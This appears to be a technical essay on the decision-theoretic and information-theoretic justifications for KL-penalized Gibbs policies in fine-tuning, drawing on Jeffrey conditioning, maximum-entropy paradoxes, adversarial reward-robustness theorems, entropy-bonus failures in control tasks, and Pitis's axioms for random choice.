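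With a positive β some wrong answers remain, and the policy follows a rule that the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for uncertain evidence. In Jeffrey's example, someone sees a color in dim light and decides that it is blue with probability .7. Jeffrey conditioning sets the probability of blue to .7 and leaves the probabilities of everything else, given blue and given not blue, as they were. For a policy with success rate q, the rule is

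π(y) = q π_ref(y | success) + (1 − q) π_ref(y | failure).

Suppose π_ref succeeds 20% of the time and β is 1/ln 16, or about .36. The odds of success rise from 1:4 to 4:1, so the new policy succeeds 80% of the time. If π_ref gave two correct answers probabilities of .15 and .05 and two wrong ones .60 and .20, the new policy gives the correct answers .60 and .20 and the wrong ones .15 and .05, so the ratio within each class is still 3:1.

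Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012) note in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods* that minimizing KL divergence subject to a new probability for one event always gives Jeffrey's rule. The rule suits evidence that bears only on whether the event occurred. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem provides such evidence. If a quarter of π_ref's correct answers come from faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number, then a quarter of the target policy's correct answers do too.

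Jeffrey's observer gets .7 by looking at the color, whereas the developer gets 80% by choosing β. The rule doesn't imply that a model able to answer correctly every time should be wrong one time in five. A fixed β also gives different success rates on prompts with different base rates. The same factor of 16 raises a base rate of 1% to 14%, and one of 50% to 94%. To fix where the update ends rather than how strong it is, the developer would have to require a particular success rate.

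### A die that lands odd

Agreement between maximum entropy and conditioning does not extend far beyond such cases. Seidenfeld set out its limits in *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986). His Result 1 shows that, starting from a uniform prior, the two methods agree if every constraint sets the probability of some event to 0 or 1. For example, if we learn only that a fair die landed odd, both methods give 1, 3 and 5 a probability of one third each.

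Conditioning and maximizing entropy can give different answers when one of the constraints is an average. Suppose a die has a known mean of 3.5, so that maximum entropy gives each face a probability of one sixth, and the next toss lands odd. Conditioning on this gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of one third each, with a mean of 3. Maximizing entropy again, with the mean kept at 3.5 and the even faces ruled out, gives them probabilities of .216, .318 and .466, which makes a five more than twice as likely as a one.

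Gaifman and Vasudevan describe what they take to be Jaynes's solution. He distinguished a statement about a distribution, such as its mean, from a statement about an event, such as a toss landing odd. Maximum entropy uses the first kind to choose a prior, and Bayes' rule then updates that prior on the second. The mean of 3.5 applies to the die's tosses overall, not to the subset that land odd, so the reasoner should not impose it again after seeing the result. The reasoner returns to maximum entropy only if the original constraints turn out to be incomplete, and then chooses a new prior instead of updating the old one.

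This is a good answer, and the right probabilities for the die are surely one third each. The answer also limits what the maximum entropy principle can justify. Gaifman and Vasudevan think Jaynes clearly never proposed the principle as a way to update an existing distribution. A KL-penalized policy starts from an existing distribution, so Jaynes's authority supports it less than the shared formula suggests.

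### Reports of an average

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had raised a more general difficulty in 1971. A three-sided die makes it easy to see. With no information, maximum entropy gives each of the faces 1, 2 and 3 a probability of one third. If someone reports the mean, the three probabilities become proportional to 1, t and t², where t depends on the report, and the middle face has probability

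t/(1 + t + t²) = 1/(1 + t + 1/t).

Since t + 1/t is at least 2, the probability of a two is at most one third, and any reported mean other than 2 lowers it below that.

That is strange, because a rational person's present belief should be the average of the beliefs they might hold after hearing the report, weighted by how likely each report is. The average of numbers that are at most one third can equal one third only if every one of them is one third. So the reasoner, who supposedly started out ignorant, must be certain in advance that the mean will be 2.

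*Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (Shimony, 1973) extended the result to every quantity X with at least three different values. The following short proof also covers a non-uniform reference q. After a report, the ratio of the new probability of y to the old is exp(λX(y))/Z, and its average over the possible reports must be 1 for every y. Unless λ is certain to be zero, that average is a strictly convex function of X, so it can equal 1 at no more than two values of X.

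Defenders of Jaynes rejected the objection. Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, argued that the result demonstrates consistency with Bayes' equation. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, maintained that the difficulty remained and came close to inconsistency. Jaynes, quoted by Gaifman and Vasudevan, denied that the report has a well-defined probability until someone specifies the propositions and the sample space. If it has none, there is no weighted average to compare with present belief.

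Gaifman and Vasudevan reply with an argument that doesn't require probabilities for the reports. They call an updating method deceptive if some event becomes less probable under every report that changes any probabilities. In the example of the three-sided die, a reasoner named Ann would pay 33.3 cents now for a ticket that pays a dollar if the die shows a two. If the reported mean is 2.3, she will sell the ticket for 31.0 cents. She could have seen before any report that she cannot gain from the two trades and will lose unless the reported mean is exactly 2.

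Not every average has this effect. Gaifman and Vasudevan show that a die with faces 1 to 5 and 7 has no event that always becomes less probable, although Shimony's theorem still applies. For an ordinary die, the effect depends on how the faces are numbered. Learning the average number of spots lowers the probability of rolling 2 to 5 or leaves it at two thirds. If the faces are renumbered so that 1 and 6 get the middle values, learning the new average raises the probability of the other four faces or leaves it unchanged. Someone who could choose which average to hear could therefore choose the direction of the change in advance.

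On their reading of Jaynes, a well-posed problem does not allow that freedom. The reasoner must already know which quantity reflects the physical influences on the die. An actual die's hollowed-out spots shift its center of gravity, which is a reason to think the chances vary steadily with the number of spots. That knowledge already makes it reasonable to expect the probability of rolling a 2, 3, 4 or 5 to be at most two thirds.

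Seidenfeld's Result 3 applies the criticism to Jaynes's original problem, in which the average comes from past tosses. It concerns exchangeable Bayesian models, in which the order of the tosses does not matter. For every such model, there is at least one possible average after which its prediction for the next toss differs from the maximum entropy distribution.

Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, calculate what a Bayesian would predict for a three-sided die from a novelty shop after a friend has tossed it many times and reported an average of 2. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of one third. An average of 2 implies that a one and a three are equally likely, so each can have a probability from 0 to .5, and a two has the remainder. If every combination of probabilities was equally plausible beforehand, averaging over the remaining possibilities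 gives .25 for a one, .5 for a two and .25 for a three.

Their answer depends on the prior. They accept maximum entropy for a die from a shop known to sell fair ones, and the transition between the two cases is gradual. If the prior is equivalent to having already seen each face 50 times, then after conditioning on a long-run mean of 2, the probability of rolling a two is about .336. David Miller and Hossein Soleimani replied in 2015 that results from information theory give the maximum entropy answer a stronger objective basis, and they questioned the Bayesian calculation. But counting results of that kind assume that all sequences of tosses are equally likely, which amounts to assuming a fair die. If the die is certainly fair, we can infer from an observed average of 4.5 how the past tosses were probably distributed, but the probabilities for the next toss don't change.

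Little of this is a reason to avoid Gibbs policies. The rule that present beliefs should be the average of future ones does not apply to behavior, because a developer may know that training will make a response less common and want exactly that. The theorem does show that "the average reward is ρ" is not evidence on which π_ref can be conditioned, at least not across all values of ρ. Conditioning on a real event does satisfy the rule, as the coin example shows. The kept responses have the distribution .363, .274, .363, and the discarded ones .828, .172, 0. The coin lands heads 27.6% of the time, and averaging the two distributions with that weighting gives π_ref.

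### Judy Benjamin

*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) poses a related puzzle about conditional information, using a scene from the film *Private Benjamin*. In the version in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (Douven and Romeijn, 2009), Judy Benjamin is lost in an area with a Red and a Blue half. Each half has a Headquarters section and a Second Company section, and she is equally likely to be in any of the four sections. She then hears over the radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in the Headquarters section.

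The message seems to give no information about whether she is in Red territory, so most people expect that probability to stay at one half. Minimizing KL divergence lowers it to .467, because moving the distribution within Red away from even odds adds to the divergence only in proportion to the probability of being in Red. The amount added per unit of that probability is log 2 minus the entropy of a 3:1 split, or .131 nats, and the total divergence is smallest when the odds of Red are multiplied by exp(−.131). Odds of 1:3 would have the same effect, and any message of this form other than "even odds" makes Red less likely.

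Seidenfeld's Result 4 shows that, whatever the prior, if KL updating imposes new odds between two disjoint events that do not cover all the possibilities, their combined probability falls. Replacing a uniform prior with a better-informed one therefore does not remove the problem.

Some philosophers defend the lower figure. Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, argues that Judy charitably assumes her informant's message leaves out nothing relevant. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* contends that critics make improper independence assumptions and that an intuitive approach supports maximum entropy. Douven and Romeijn would instead minimize the divergence with its arguments swapped, which keeps Red at exactly one half because the term for the new odds no longer depends on Red's new probability. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy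 Benjamin*, discusses their position as the rival to Vasudevan's.

The puzzle has an exact counterpart in fine-tuning. Suppose a model refuses half of some class of requests and explains half of its refusals, and the developer wants it to explain three quarters of them. The developer can require this by assigning a reward of 1 to an explained refusal, −3 to an unexplained one and 0 to any other response, and requiring an average reward of 0. The policy closest to the original in KL divergence explains three quarters of its refusals, but it refuses only 46.7% of the requests. If the developer requires an explanation for every refusal, the refusal rate falls to one third.

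Such a shift in a belief must be justified by evidence, whereas in a policy it is a side effect that the developer may or may not mind. The developer can prevent it by also requiring the refusal rate to stay at one half, which gives .375 for explained refusals and .125 for unexplained ones, but must think to add this requirement. An objective that minimizes the overall change in the policy, as measured by KL divergence, can still change a rate that nobody intended to change.

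### Filtering before or after training

Developers often combine a reward with a filter, for example one that blocks responses with personal data. Sampling from π_ref and redrawing whenever a response fails the filter is the same as conditioning π_ref on the set A of acceptable responses. Does it matter whether developers apply the filter before or after the reward?

With β fixed, it does not. Reweighting multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β), and conditioning multiplies it by 1 if the response is in A and by 0 otherwise. Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so both procedures lead to a policy proportional to

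π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) 1_A(y),

where 1_A(y) is 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest. The normalizing constant takes care of itself. This holds for the exact target policies, provided that the rewards do not change and at least one response passes the filter.

When the expected reward is fixed, the order does matter, because β then depends on which distribution has to meet the requirement. Seidenfeld's die is one example, with spots as the reward and "odd" as the filter. The three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are a more extreme example. Their reference probabilities are again .7, .2 and .1, the required average reward is 1, and the filter blocks the response with reward 0.

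| Procedure | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 1.03, filter before or after | .430 | .570 | 1.57 |
| Require an average of 1, then filter | .430 | .570 | 1.57 |
| Filter, then require exactly 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Filter, then require at least 1 | .667 | .333 | 1.33 |

In the third row, the filter alone raises the average to 1.33, so the requirement forces the model to lower the probability of its best response. A minimum requirement avoids this absurd result but still gives a different policy from applying the filter last. With a fixed KL divergence budget, the policy depends on the order for the same reason: the β that uses up the budget varies with the starting distribution.

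A fixed β therefore acts like evidence of fixed strength in a Bayesian update, even where exp(r/β) is not the probability of any natural event. Developers can train first and add a filter later without retraining, and the target is the same as if they had filtered first. Under a reward constraint, Jaynes's solution would be to impose the average once and then only condition, as in the second row. That makes sense for a belief about a die, whose mean does not change because one toss came up odd. But a developer who promised users an average reward of 1 presumably meant the average over the responses they actually receive after filtering.

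## Guarantees against the worst case

A forecaster who knows only that a die averages 4.5 could choose the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected penalty across all distributions with that average. Grünwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, proves that this forecast is the maximum entropy distribution if the penalty is logarithmic. Under a related theorem in reinforcement learning, the KL penalty protects against errors in the reward. That theorem applies directly to choices, and it provides a reason to use a randomized policy.

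### Grünwald's game

A forecaster announces a distribution q over the outcomes. An imaginary opponent, nature, picks the true distribution p from those that satisfy the constraint. The outcome x is a random draw from p, and the forecaster loses −log q(x). This log loss is small if q gave x a high probability and infinite if q gave it zero probability.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a short proof for constraints on averages. For the die, the maximum entropy distribution p* is proportional to exp(0.37x), so the loss −log p*(x) is a constant minus 0.37x. Its expected value depends only on the mean of x, which the constraint fixes at 4.5, so the expected loss is 1.61 nats whether the die gives half fours and half fives, or 30% ones and 70% sixes. Any other forecast q has a higher worst-case expected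 loss, because the die's true distribution could be p*, and the expected loss would then be H(p*) + KL(p*‖q), which is more than 1.61 nats.

Grünwald shows that log loss arises naturally in betting. Suppose that a ticket on any face of the die costs one dollar and pays six if that face comes up. A gambler who plays once and wants the highest expected winnings should stake everything on the most likely face. A gambler who reinvests the proceeds over many rounds would soon lose everything that way. Capital after many rounds is a product of one factor per round, so its long-run growth depends on the expected logarithm of the fraction staked on the winning face. Dividing capital among the faces in the maximum entropy proportions makes it grow by log 6 − 1.61, or about 0.18 nats per round, under every distribution with a mean of 4.5, which is roughly 20% a round in the long run. Staking half on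 four and half on five would triple the capital every round if only those faces came up, but would lose all of it the first time a six came up.

If the tickets have unequal payouts, the same reasoning leads to the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the reference measure, which in this game is the distribution implied by the bookmaker's odds.

### Safe and unsafe uses of the forecast

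Grünwald concludes that p* is above all a strategy for this game, and that it may be "wrong yet useful" as a guess about the true distribution. He therefore ranks its uses by how safe they are. The safest is to estimate a quantity that is a linear function of the constrained one, since the estimate is then correct under every distribution that satisfies the constraint. One example is the expected payout of a ticket that pays a dollar per spot. Another is the forecaster's average log loss, so someone who uses p* knows how well the forecasts will do on average even if p* is wrong.

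The probability of a six is a riskier estimate. Maximum entropy gives .347, but an average of 4.5 is compatible with any probability from 0 to .7. The estimate is at least well defined if everyone agrees on the reference measure. Grünwald ranks lowest the estimates that change with how the forecaster happens to list the outcomes, and he advises against using maximum entropy for these at all.

The guarantee also depends on the penalty. Grünwald and Dawid show that every loss function has its own entropy, and that maximizing this entropy leads, under fairly general conditions, to the most cautious decision for that loss. Suppose the forecaster must name the next face and loses 1 if the guess is wrong. The entropy for this loss is 1 minus the largest probability in p. Among distributions with a mean of 4.5, it is highest when faces three to six each have probability one quarter. A cautious forecaster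 can then guess three, four, five or six with probabilities of .1, .2, .3 and .4, and will be right at least 25% of the time whichever of these distributions is the true one. Guessing with the probabilities that maximize Shannon entropy could be right only 20% of the time, and always guessing six might never be right.

The cautious probabilities in this example rise linearly, so the exponential comes from log loss rather than from caution alone. Grünwald and Dawid consider log loss clearly appropriate for data compression and repeated betting. They take no position on whether to plan for the worst case at all, and note that doing so has its own problems.

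### Why a policy is not a forecast

A developer's choice of policy differs from Grünwald's game in three ways. The game's constraint limits what nature can do, whereas the reward constraint limits the policy. The responses come from the policy itself rather than from an unknown distribution. And the assistant does not incur a loss of −log π(y) for giving response y.

The theorem does help an observer predict an unfamiliar assistant. For the earlier prompt, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of .7, .2 and .1, suppose the observer knows only that the assistant's average reward is 1. Forecasting its responses with the Gibbs probabilities of .363, .274 and .363 gives an expected log loss 0.316 nats lower than forecasting with π_ref, whichever policy with that average reward the assistant follows. This is a good reason to describe an unknown assistant by a Gibbs policy, but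 it doesn't justify building an assistant to follow one.

### An adversary who changes the reward

For a policy, the relevant uncertainty is about how good each response really is. Suppose that the true reward is r(y) − Δ(y), where Δ(y) is the amount by which the reward model overrates y. For any policy π and any error Δ,

log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≥ log E_π[(π_ref/π) exp(Δ/β)] ≥ E_π[Δ]/β − KL(π‖π_ref),

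where E_ref and E_π are averages over responses from π_ref and from π. The first inequality holds because the middle term leaves out any responses that π never gives. The second is Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ E_π[r − Δ] + β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

The two sides are equal when Δ = β log(π/π_ref), so the penalized reward on the left is the minimum of the right side over Δ. The right side describes a game against an adversary who picks Δ to lower the policy's reward. Each choice of Δ also adds β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] to the total, which limits how much the adversary can gain. A developer who maximizes penalized reward therefore chooses the policy that does best against this adversary.

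Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derived a version of this result for single decisions. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extend it to tasks with many steps and to other divergences. They also replace the payment with a limit, under which the adversary can choose any Δ that satisfies

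E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

The worst Δ exactly meets this limit, so the penalty on Δ is zero. The penalized reward is therefore a lower bound on the policy's true expected reward as long as the error stays within the limit.

For the Gibbs policy, β log(π_β/π_ref) equals r − β log Z. Subtracting this from r leaves every response with the same reward, β log Z. In the example with β = 1.03, the adversary changes the rewards of the best, middle and worst responses from 2, 1 and 0 to .675 each. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that this indifference between responses is typical of equilibrium in games. A policy that favored one response more heavily would give the adversary more to gain by cutting that response's reward.

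| Policy | Expected reward if r is correct | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One third each | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| Gibbs, β = 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.675 |
| Always the best-rated response | 2.00 | −0.37 |

In the earlier example, all three rewards were known, so it was unclear what ignorance the policy's randomness could express. Under the adversarial reading, the rewards are only estimates, and the policy spreads its probability to hedge against errors in them.

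### The errors that the limit allows

Under this limit, no response can be overrated by more than β log(1/π_ref(y)), which in the example is 0.37 for the worst-rated response, 1.65 for the middle one and 2.37 for the best. The adversary can therefore overrate a response by more if π_ref rarely gives it. The chance that π_ref produces a response overrated by t or more is at most exp(−t/β). The average of Δ under π_ref can't be positive, so if the adversary overrates some responses, it must underrate others.

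Errors beyond the limit lower the guarantee by β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)], which is small if Δ only slightly exceeds the limit. The guarantee is worthless if large errors are common enough to make the average in this expression infinite, as they are when the errors are heavy-tailed.

The theorem doesn't limit how much the estimates can underrate responses, because underrating only means that the true reward is higher than estimated. As a result, it guarantees a minimum reward but not an improvement over the original model, π_ref. Suppose the response with an estimated reward of 0 is really worth 10 and the other two estimates are right, which the theorem allows. The Gibbs policy earns about 4.6, well above its guarantee of .675, but π_ref would have earned 7.4.

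The robustness argument favors the KL penalty over others only if a developer has reason to expect the particular kind of reward errors that the KL limit allows. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), prove a similar result for a broad class of penalties. The penalty determines the limit on the adversary, so a chi-squared penalty protects against a different set of errors. A theorem in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) makes robustness look even less distinctive. For any set of possible rewards, some reward function has a maximum entropy policy that is the most cautious policy for that set. The proof defines this reward as log π*, where π* is the cautious policy, so one has to solve the problem before writing down the reward. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, accordingly lists robustness among the justifications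 that do not single out the exponential form.

### Evidence from simulated robots

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that the objective with a plain entropy bonus equals the worst-case reward over a set of similar reward functions. Its example is a choice between two arms with rewards of 2 and 1. With β = 1, the best value of the objective is log(e² + e), or 2.31, which is higher than either reward. Brekelmans and colleagues explain that this happens because the worst Δ under plain entropy is log π, which is never positive, so the adversary can only raise the rewards. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward a uniform policy leaves the optimal policy unchanged but lowers the guarantee to 1.62, and the true reward may then be lower than the estimate for some actions. The original analysis also implied that a stronger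 entropy bonus could make a policy less robust, and the KL penalty removes this implication.

Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks. Only the entropy-regularized agent did well under the worst-case reward, r − log π. But the average of that reward under the policy is the expected reward plus the entropy, which this agent was trained to maximize. The test therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the agent performs well under the reward errors people are likely to make.

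Their experiments with physical disturbances are more informative. In one, a simulated robot inserts a peg into a hole, and a search procedure moves the hole to the most harmful position within a given distance. Agents trained with and without an entropy bonus both succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 or 2 centimeters, only the agent trained with the bonus succeeded, and at larger distances both failed. The agent trained with the bonus had learned many routes to the hole, while the other always took the same one. When the experimenters displaced a puck during a pushing task, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient handled the larger displacements.

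The theorem for such disturbances guarantees robustness for a reward r only if the agent trains on a pessimistic substitute, which combines the logarithm of r with a term for how unpredictable the next state is. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the unpredictability term is hard to estimate in general, and that entropy regularization is not necessarily the best way to achieve robustness.

### When caution leads to the wrong choice

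*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a two-step task in which the entropy bonus makes an agent avoid the only state where it can earn a positive reward. Each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to this good state, where a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other earns −20. A positive first action leads to a dead end, where every second action earns −1.

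With β = 1 and slight discounting of the future, the entropy-regularized agent values the good state at −0.603 and the dead end at −0.304. The dead end has the higher value because the agent can act completely at random there and collect the full entropy bonus, whereas success in the good state requires precision. The policy that exactly optimizes the objective goes to the dead end 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic, which used a bell-curve policy in this experiment, went there almost always. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned the right plan.

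The adversary also explains this failure. A uniform reference policy has a one-in-ten chance of choosing an action in the narrow successful range, so the limit allows the true reward for success to be lower by log 10, or about 2.3. That would reduce it from 1 to −1.3, which is worse than the certain −1 of the dead end. The agent is guarding against an error that this task does not contain.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that such traps can be arbitrarily harmful. For any task with continuous actions, one can add intermediate states that leave the best policy unchanged but make the entropy-regularized optimum at a chosen state follow any distribution. Doing this at every state can make that optimum earn as little as the worst policy in the original task. The theorem proves that these tasks exist, but it doesn't show that they are common.

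Simulations by Zhang and colleagues suggest the problem occurs in practice. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and walking on four legs, and better on three other tasks. It learned quickly with a simplified model of the quadrotor but always failed with realistic dynamics. The two algorithms differ in more than the entropy bonus, so the comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. The researchers therefore trained a second value estimate on the same data without the entropy term, and at critical moments it favored the corrective action that soft actor-critic missed. When they let the algorithm switch to this estimate wherever the two disagreed strongly, this mostly corrected its behavior on the vehicle and the quadrotor.

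On the tasks where soft actor-critic did better, the same distortion helped during training. In an obstacle task, PPO got stuck behind a wall, while soft actor-critic found a way around it. A developer could get this exploration benefit by using an entropy bonus early in training and removing it later.

### Would a reward model make these errors?

The adversary resembles a learned reward model in two ways. If raters compared responses sampled from π_ref, the reward model has seen few examples of the responses that π_ref rarely gives, and the limit allows the adversary large errors on those same responses. Training also shifts probability toward responses that the reward model overrates, so the errors that matter most depend on the policy, as the adversary's do.

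The resemblance is weaker in other respects. In the worst case for a Gibbs policy, all responses are equally good and every difference in estimated reward is spurious. A reward model that has learned anything from its comparisons should be more accurate than that. Its mistakes are also likely to follow recognizable features, such as flattery or length, whereas the limit depends only on how probable a response is under π_ref. If half of π_ref's responses are flattering, then under the limit the reward model can overrate them all by at most β log 2.

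When the developer lowers β, the allowed errors shrink proportionally, but the reward model's actual errors do not. Suppose that 1% of π_ref's responses are flattering, and that the reward model overrates each of them by 2 and scores everything else correctly. With β = 1, this error lowers the guaranteed reward by 0.06. With β = 0.1, the reduction is 1.54, so most of the protection disappears when the developer optimizes strongly.

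A developer could try to measure the damage by having careful raters rescore a sample of responses from π_ref and averaging exp(Δ/β), but at low temperatures that average depends almost entirely on rare responses. If only one response in 10,000 were flattering, the guarantee at β = 0.1 would still fall by 1.08, but a sample of 1,000 responses would have a 90% chance of containing no flattering ones.

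## Deriving random choice from axioms about choice

An agent that knows the reward of every option has no errors to hedge against, and under expected utility theory it has no reason to randomize. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s version of the theory relies on the Independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same prize either way. Together with the other axioms, this makes the utility of a lottery the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An average can't exceed its largest component, so mixing a worse option with the best one lowers expected utility, and mixing equally good options leaves it unchanged.

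The entropy bonus conflicts with this axiom. Suppose β = 1 and an agent chooses between two options, each worth 2, picking each half the time. The agent values this choice at 2 + log 2, or about 2.69. If someone else tossed a coin to decide between the same options, the value would be 2.

Randomizing can help an agent that can't tell two situations apart, since varying its action may do better than repeating one that is wrong half the time. It also helps a learner, which has to try options to find out how much reward they give. But Pitis points out that these reasons for randomizing don't determine the exponential form, the entropy bonus or the temperature. He also proves that lowering the temperature never reduces the agent's expected return, excluding the bonus. The best temperature is therefore zero if the agent already knows its task and only the return matters.

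### Chance and choice

Pitis tries to remove the conflict by imposing Independence only on lotteries over fixed plans. The environment determines some events, such as whether a delivery arrives late, and the agent chooses others. A fixed plan specifies the agent's action in every situation, so all its randomness comes from the environment. For such plans, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow.

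These axioms leave open the value of a state in which the agent itself will choose at random. Pitis assumes that the environment's lotteries still average over such states in the usual way. He adds two axioms for choice, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and monotonicity. Each axiom has one part about the policy and one about the policy's value. Pitis intends them as rules for what an agent should do.

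### How IIA leads to the exponential

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed IIA in 1959 to model human choice. It requires the ratio of two options' probabilities to stay the same whatever else is available. A chooser satisfies it by giving each option a fixed positive weight and choosing in proportion to the weights. Those weights could be the rewards themselves, if the rewards are positive, so Luce's axiom alone does not make the probabilities exponential in reward.

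Pitis adds that the ratio may depend only on the difference between the two options' values. This is reasonable because utility has no natural zero, and adding 10 to every reward should not change anyone's behavior. Let ψ(d) be the odds of choosing an option over one that is worse by d. With three options, the odds of the first over the third are the odds of the first over the second times the odds of the second over the third, so

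ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂).

If a one-point utility advantage doubles the odds of choosing an option, a two-point advantage must quadruple them. Monotonicity requires a better option to have a higher probability, so the odds for an advantage of d must be ψ(d) = exp(d/β) with β positive. These odds give the Gibbs policy with a uniform reference. The axioms don't determine β because utility has no natural unit.

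IIA constrains the odds between two options only when the choice includes a third. With just two, the probability of choosing one can be any increasing function of the difference in their values, provided the two probabilities sum to 1, so a cumulative normal curve works as well as a logistic one. IIA therefore does not single out the Bradley–Terry model for raters who compare two responses at a time. The argument does apply to the policy, which chooses among a great many responses.

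IIA rules out the chi-squared penalty discussed earlier. Suppose the reference is uniform and two responses have rewards of 1 and 0. The chi-squared policy gives them odds of 5:3, but adding a response with a reward of 2 changes these odds to 2:1. Under the entropy bonus or a KL penalty, the odds would not change.

It also rules out Thompson sampling, a widely used way to learn which option is best. The learner draws a plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest value. In Pitis's example, option a is worth 2 or 5 and option b is worth 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. Option a is better in three of them, so the odds of choosing a over b are 3:1. Adding a third option known to be worth 3 changes these odds to 2:1, because the new option is best when a is worth 2 and b is worth 0. This change seems sensible, since the new option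 replaces a only when a is worth less.

Near-duplicate responses are a better-known counterexample to IIA. Pitis recommends IIA only where the options are independent. In those cases, it lets developers add or remove actions without readjusting the odds among the others.

Monotonicity forces the agent to randomize. Of three options with different values, the second-best must have a higher probability than the worst, so its probability can't be zero. An agent that always takes the best option gives both of the others zero probability, so Pitis excludes it. This agent would satisfy a weaker axiom, that a better option never has a lower probability, which also expresses the idea that better actions deserve preference. The theorem therefore describes how an agent should randomize if it does, without showing that it should randomize.

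### A price for being able to choose

The policy's form does not determine how much the agent values having a choice. To determine this, Pitis introduces Value IIA, under which an option's probability depends only on the value the agent would lose if that option were removed. The function relating the two must be the same for every option and menu.

Let f(p) be the loss from removing an option with probability p. The value of having two options is the value of either one plus the loss from removing the other, so q₁ + f(p₂) = q₂ + f(p₁), where q₁ and q₂ are the options' values on their own. The Gibbs formula gives q₁ − q₂ = β log(p₁/p₂), and therefore

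f(p₁) − f(p₂) = β log(p₁/p₂).

Several functions satisfy this equation. An agent that starts with the first of three options can gain the other two in either order, and the total value must be the same both ways. Pitis proves that only f(p) = −β log(1 − p) also meets this condition. Building a menu one option at a time then gives it a value of β log Σ exp(q/β), which equals the expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy.

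Pitis interprets the bonus as an option premium, the value of choosing an action rather than having it imposed. An agent that chooses for itself can still change its mind, so it should not prefer an external lottery with the same odds. The table compares this valuation with two others for the same Gibbs policy with β = 1.

| Values of the available options | Expected reward | With entropy bonus | With KL penalty toward uniform |
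|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 3.10 | 2.00 |
| 2, 0 | 1.76 | 2.13 | 1.43 |

An agent that always took the best option would get 2 in every row. With the entropy bonus, an extra option raises the value even if it is useless or harmful. The increase is largest when the two options are equally good, which is when it matters least which one the agent takes.

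Flexibility is valuable when an agent may learn more before choosing. For example, a diner who doesn't yet know what they will want has a reason to prefer a long menu. One version of this idea reproduces the entropy bonus exactly. Suppose that before choosing, the agent learns a separate adjustment to each option's value, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with mean zero and scale β. The expected value of the best option is then β log Σ exp(q/β), and each option's chance of being the best is its Gibbs probability. Pitis mentions this as a possible route to a fuller justification. But this agent always takes the best option given what it has learned, so its choices look random only to someone who can't see the adjustments.

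Pitis acknowledges that the theorem assumes choice is valuable without explaining why. In an assistant's case, the premium also doesn't benefit the user, who gets the same response whether it comes from the assistant's choice or an external lottery.

Value IIA is a strong assumption, as Pitis says. It contradicts expected utility, because removing one of several equally good options does not lower the expected reward a maximizer can get, however likely it was to choose that option. Some economists have kept the same choice probabilities but valued menus differently. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2012), in *Recursive Stochastic Choice*, characterize two rules that both reduce to Gibbs choice in one-off decisions. Under one, the agent has a preference for flexibility. Under the other, the agent is "error-averse" and values a menu less when undesirable options are added. Fudenberg and Strzalecki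 (2015), in *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion*, place such attitudes on a scale. In one special case, the agent always prefers to have more options, and in the others it prefers to remove options whose value falls below a threshold.

Error aversion is at least as sensible for a randomizing assistant, because an assistant that sometimes gives a bad response when one is available is better off without that response. In a single decision, the policy is the same under either attitude, but over many steps the attitude affects which states the agent seeks out, as in the task where an entropy bonus led the agent to a dead end because it could act at random there.

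### A reference policy in the axioms

For a KL penalty, Pitis replaces the axiom about the policy with a generalized IIA:

log [π(a)/π(b)] = log [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β.

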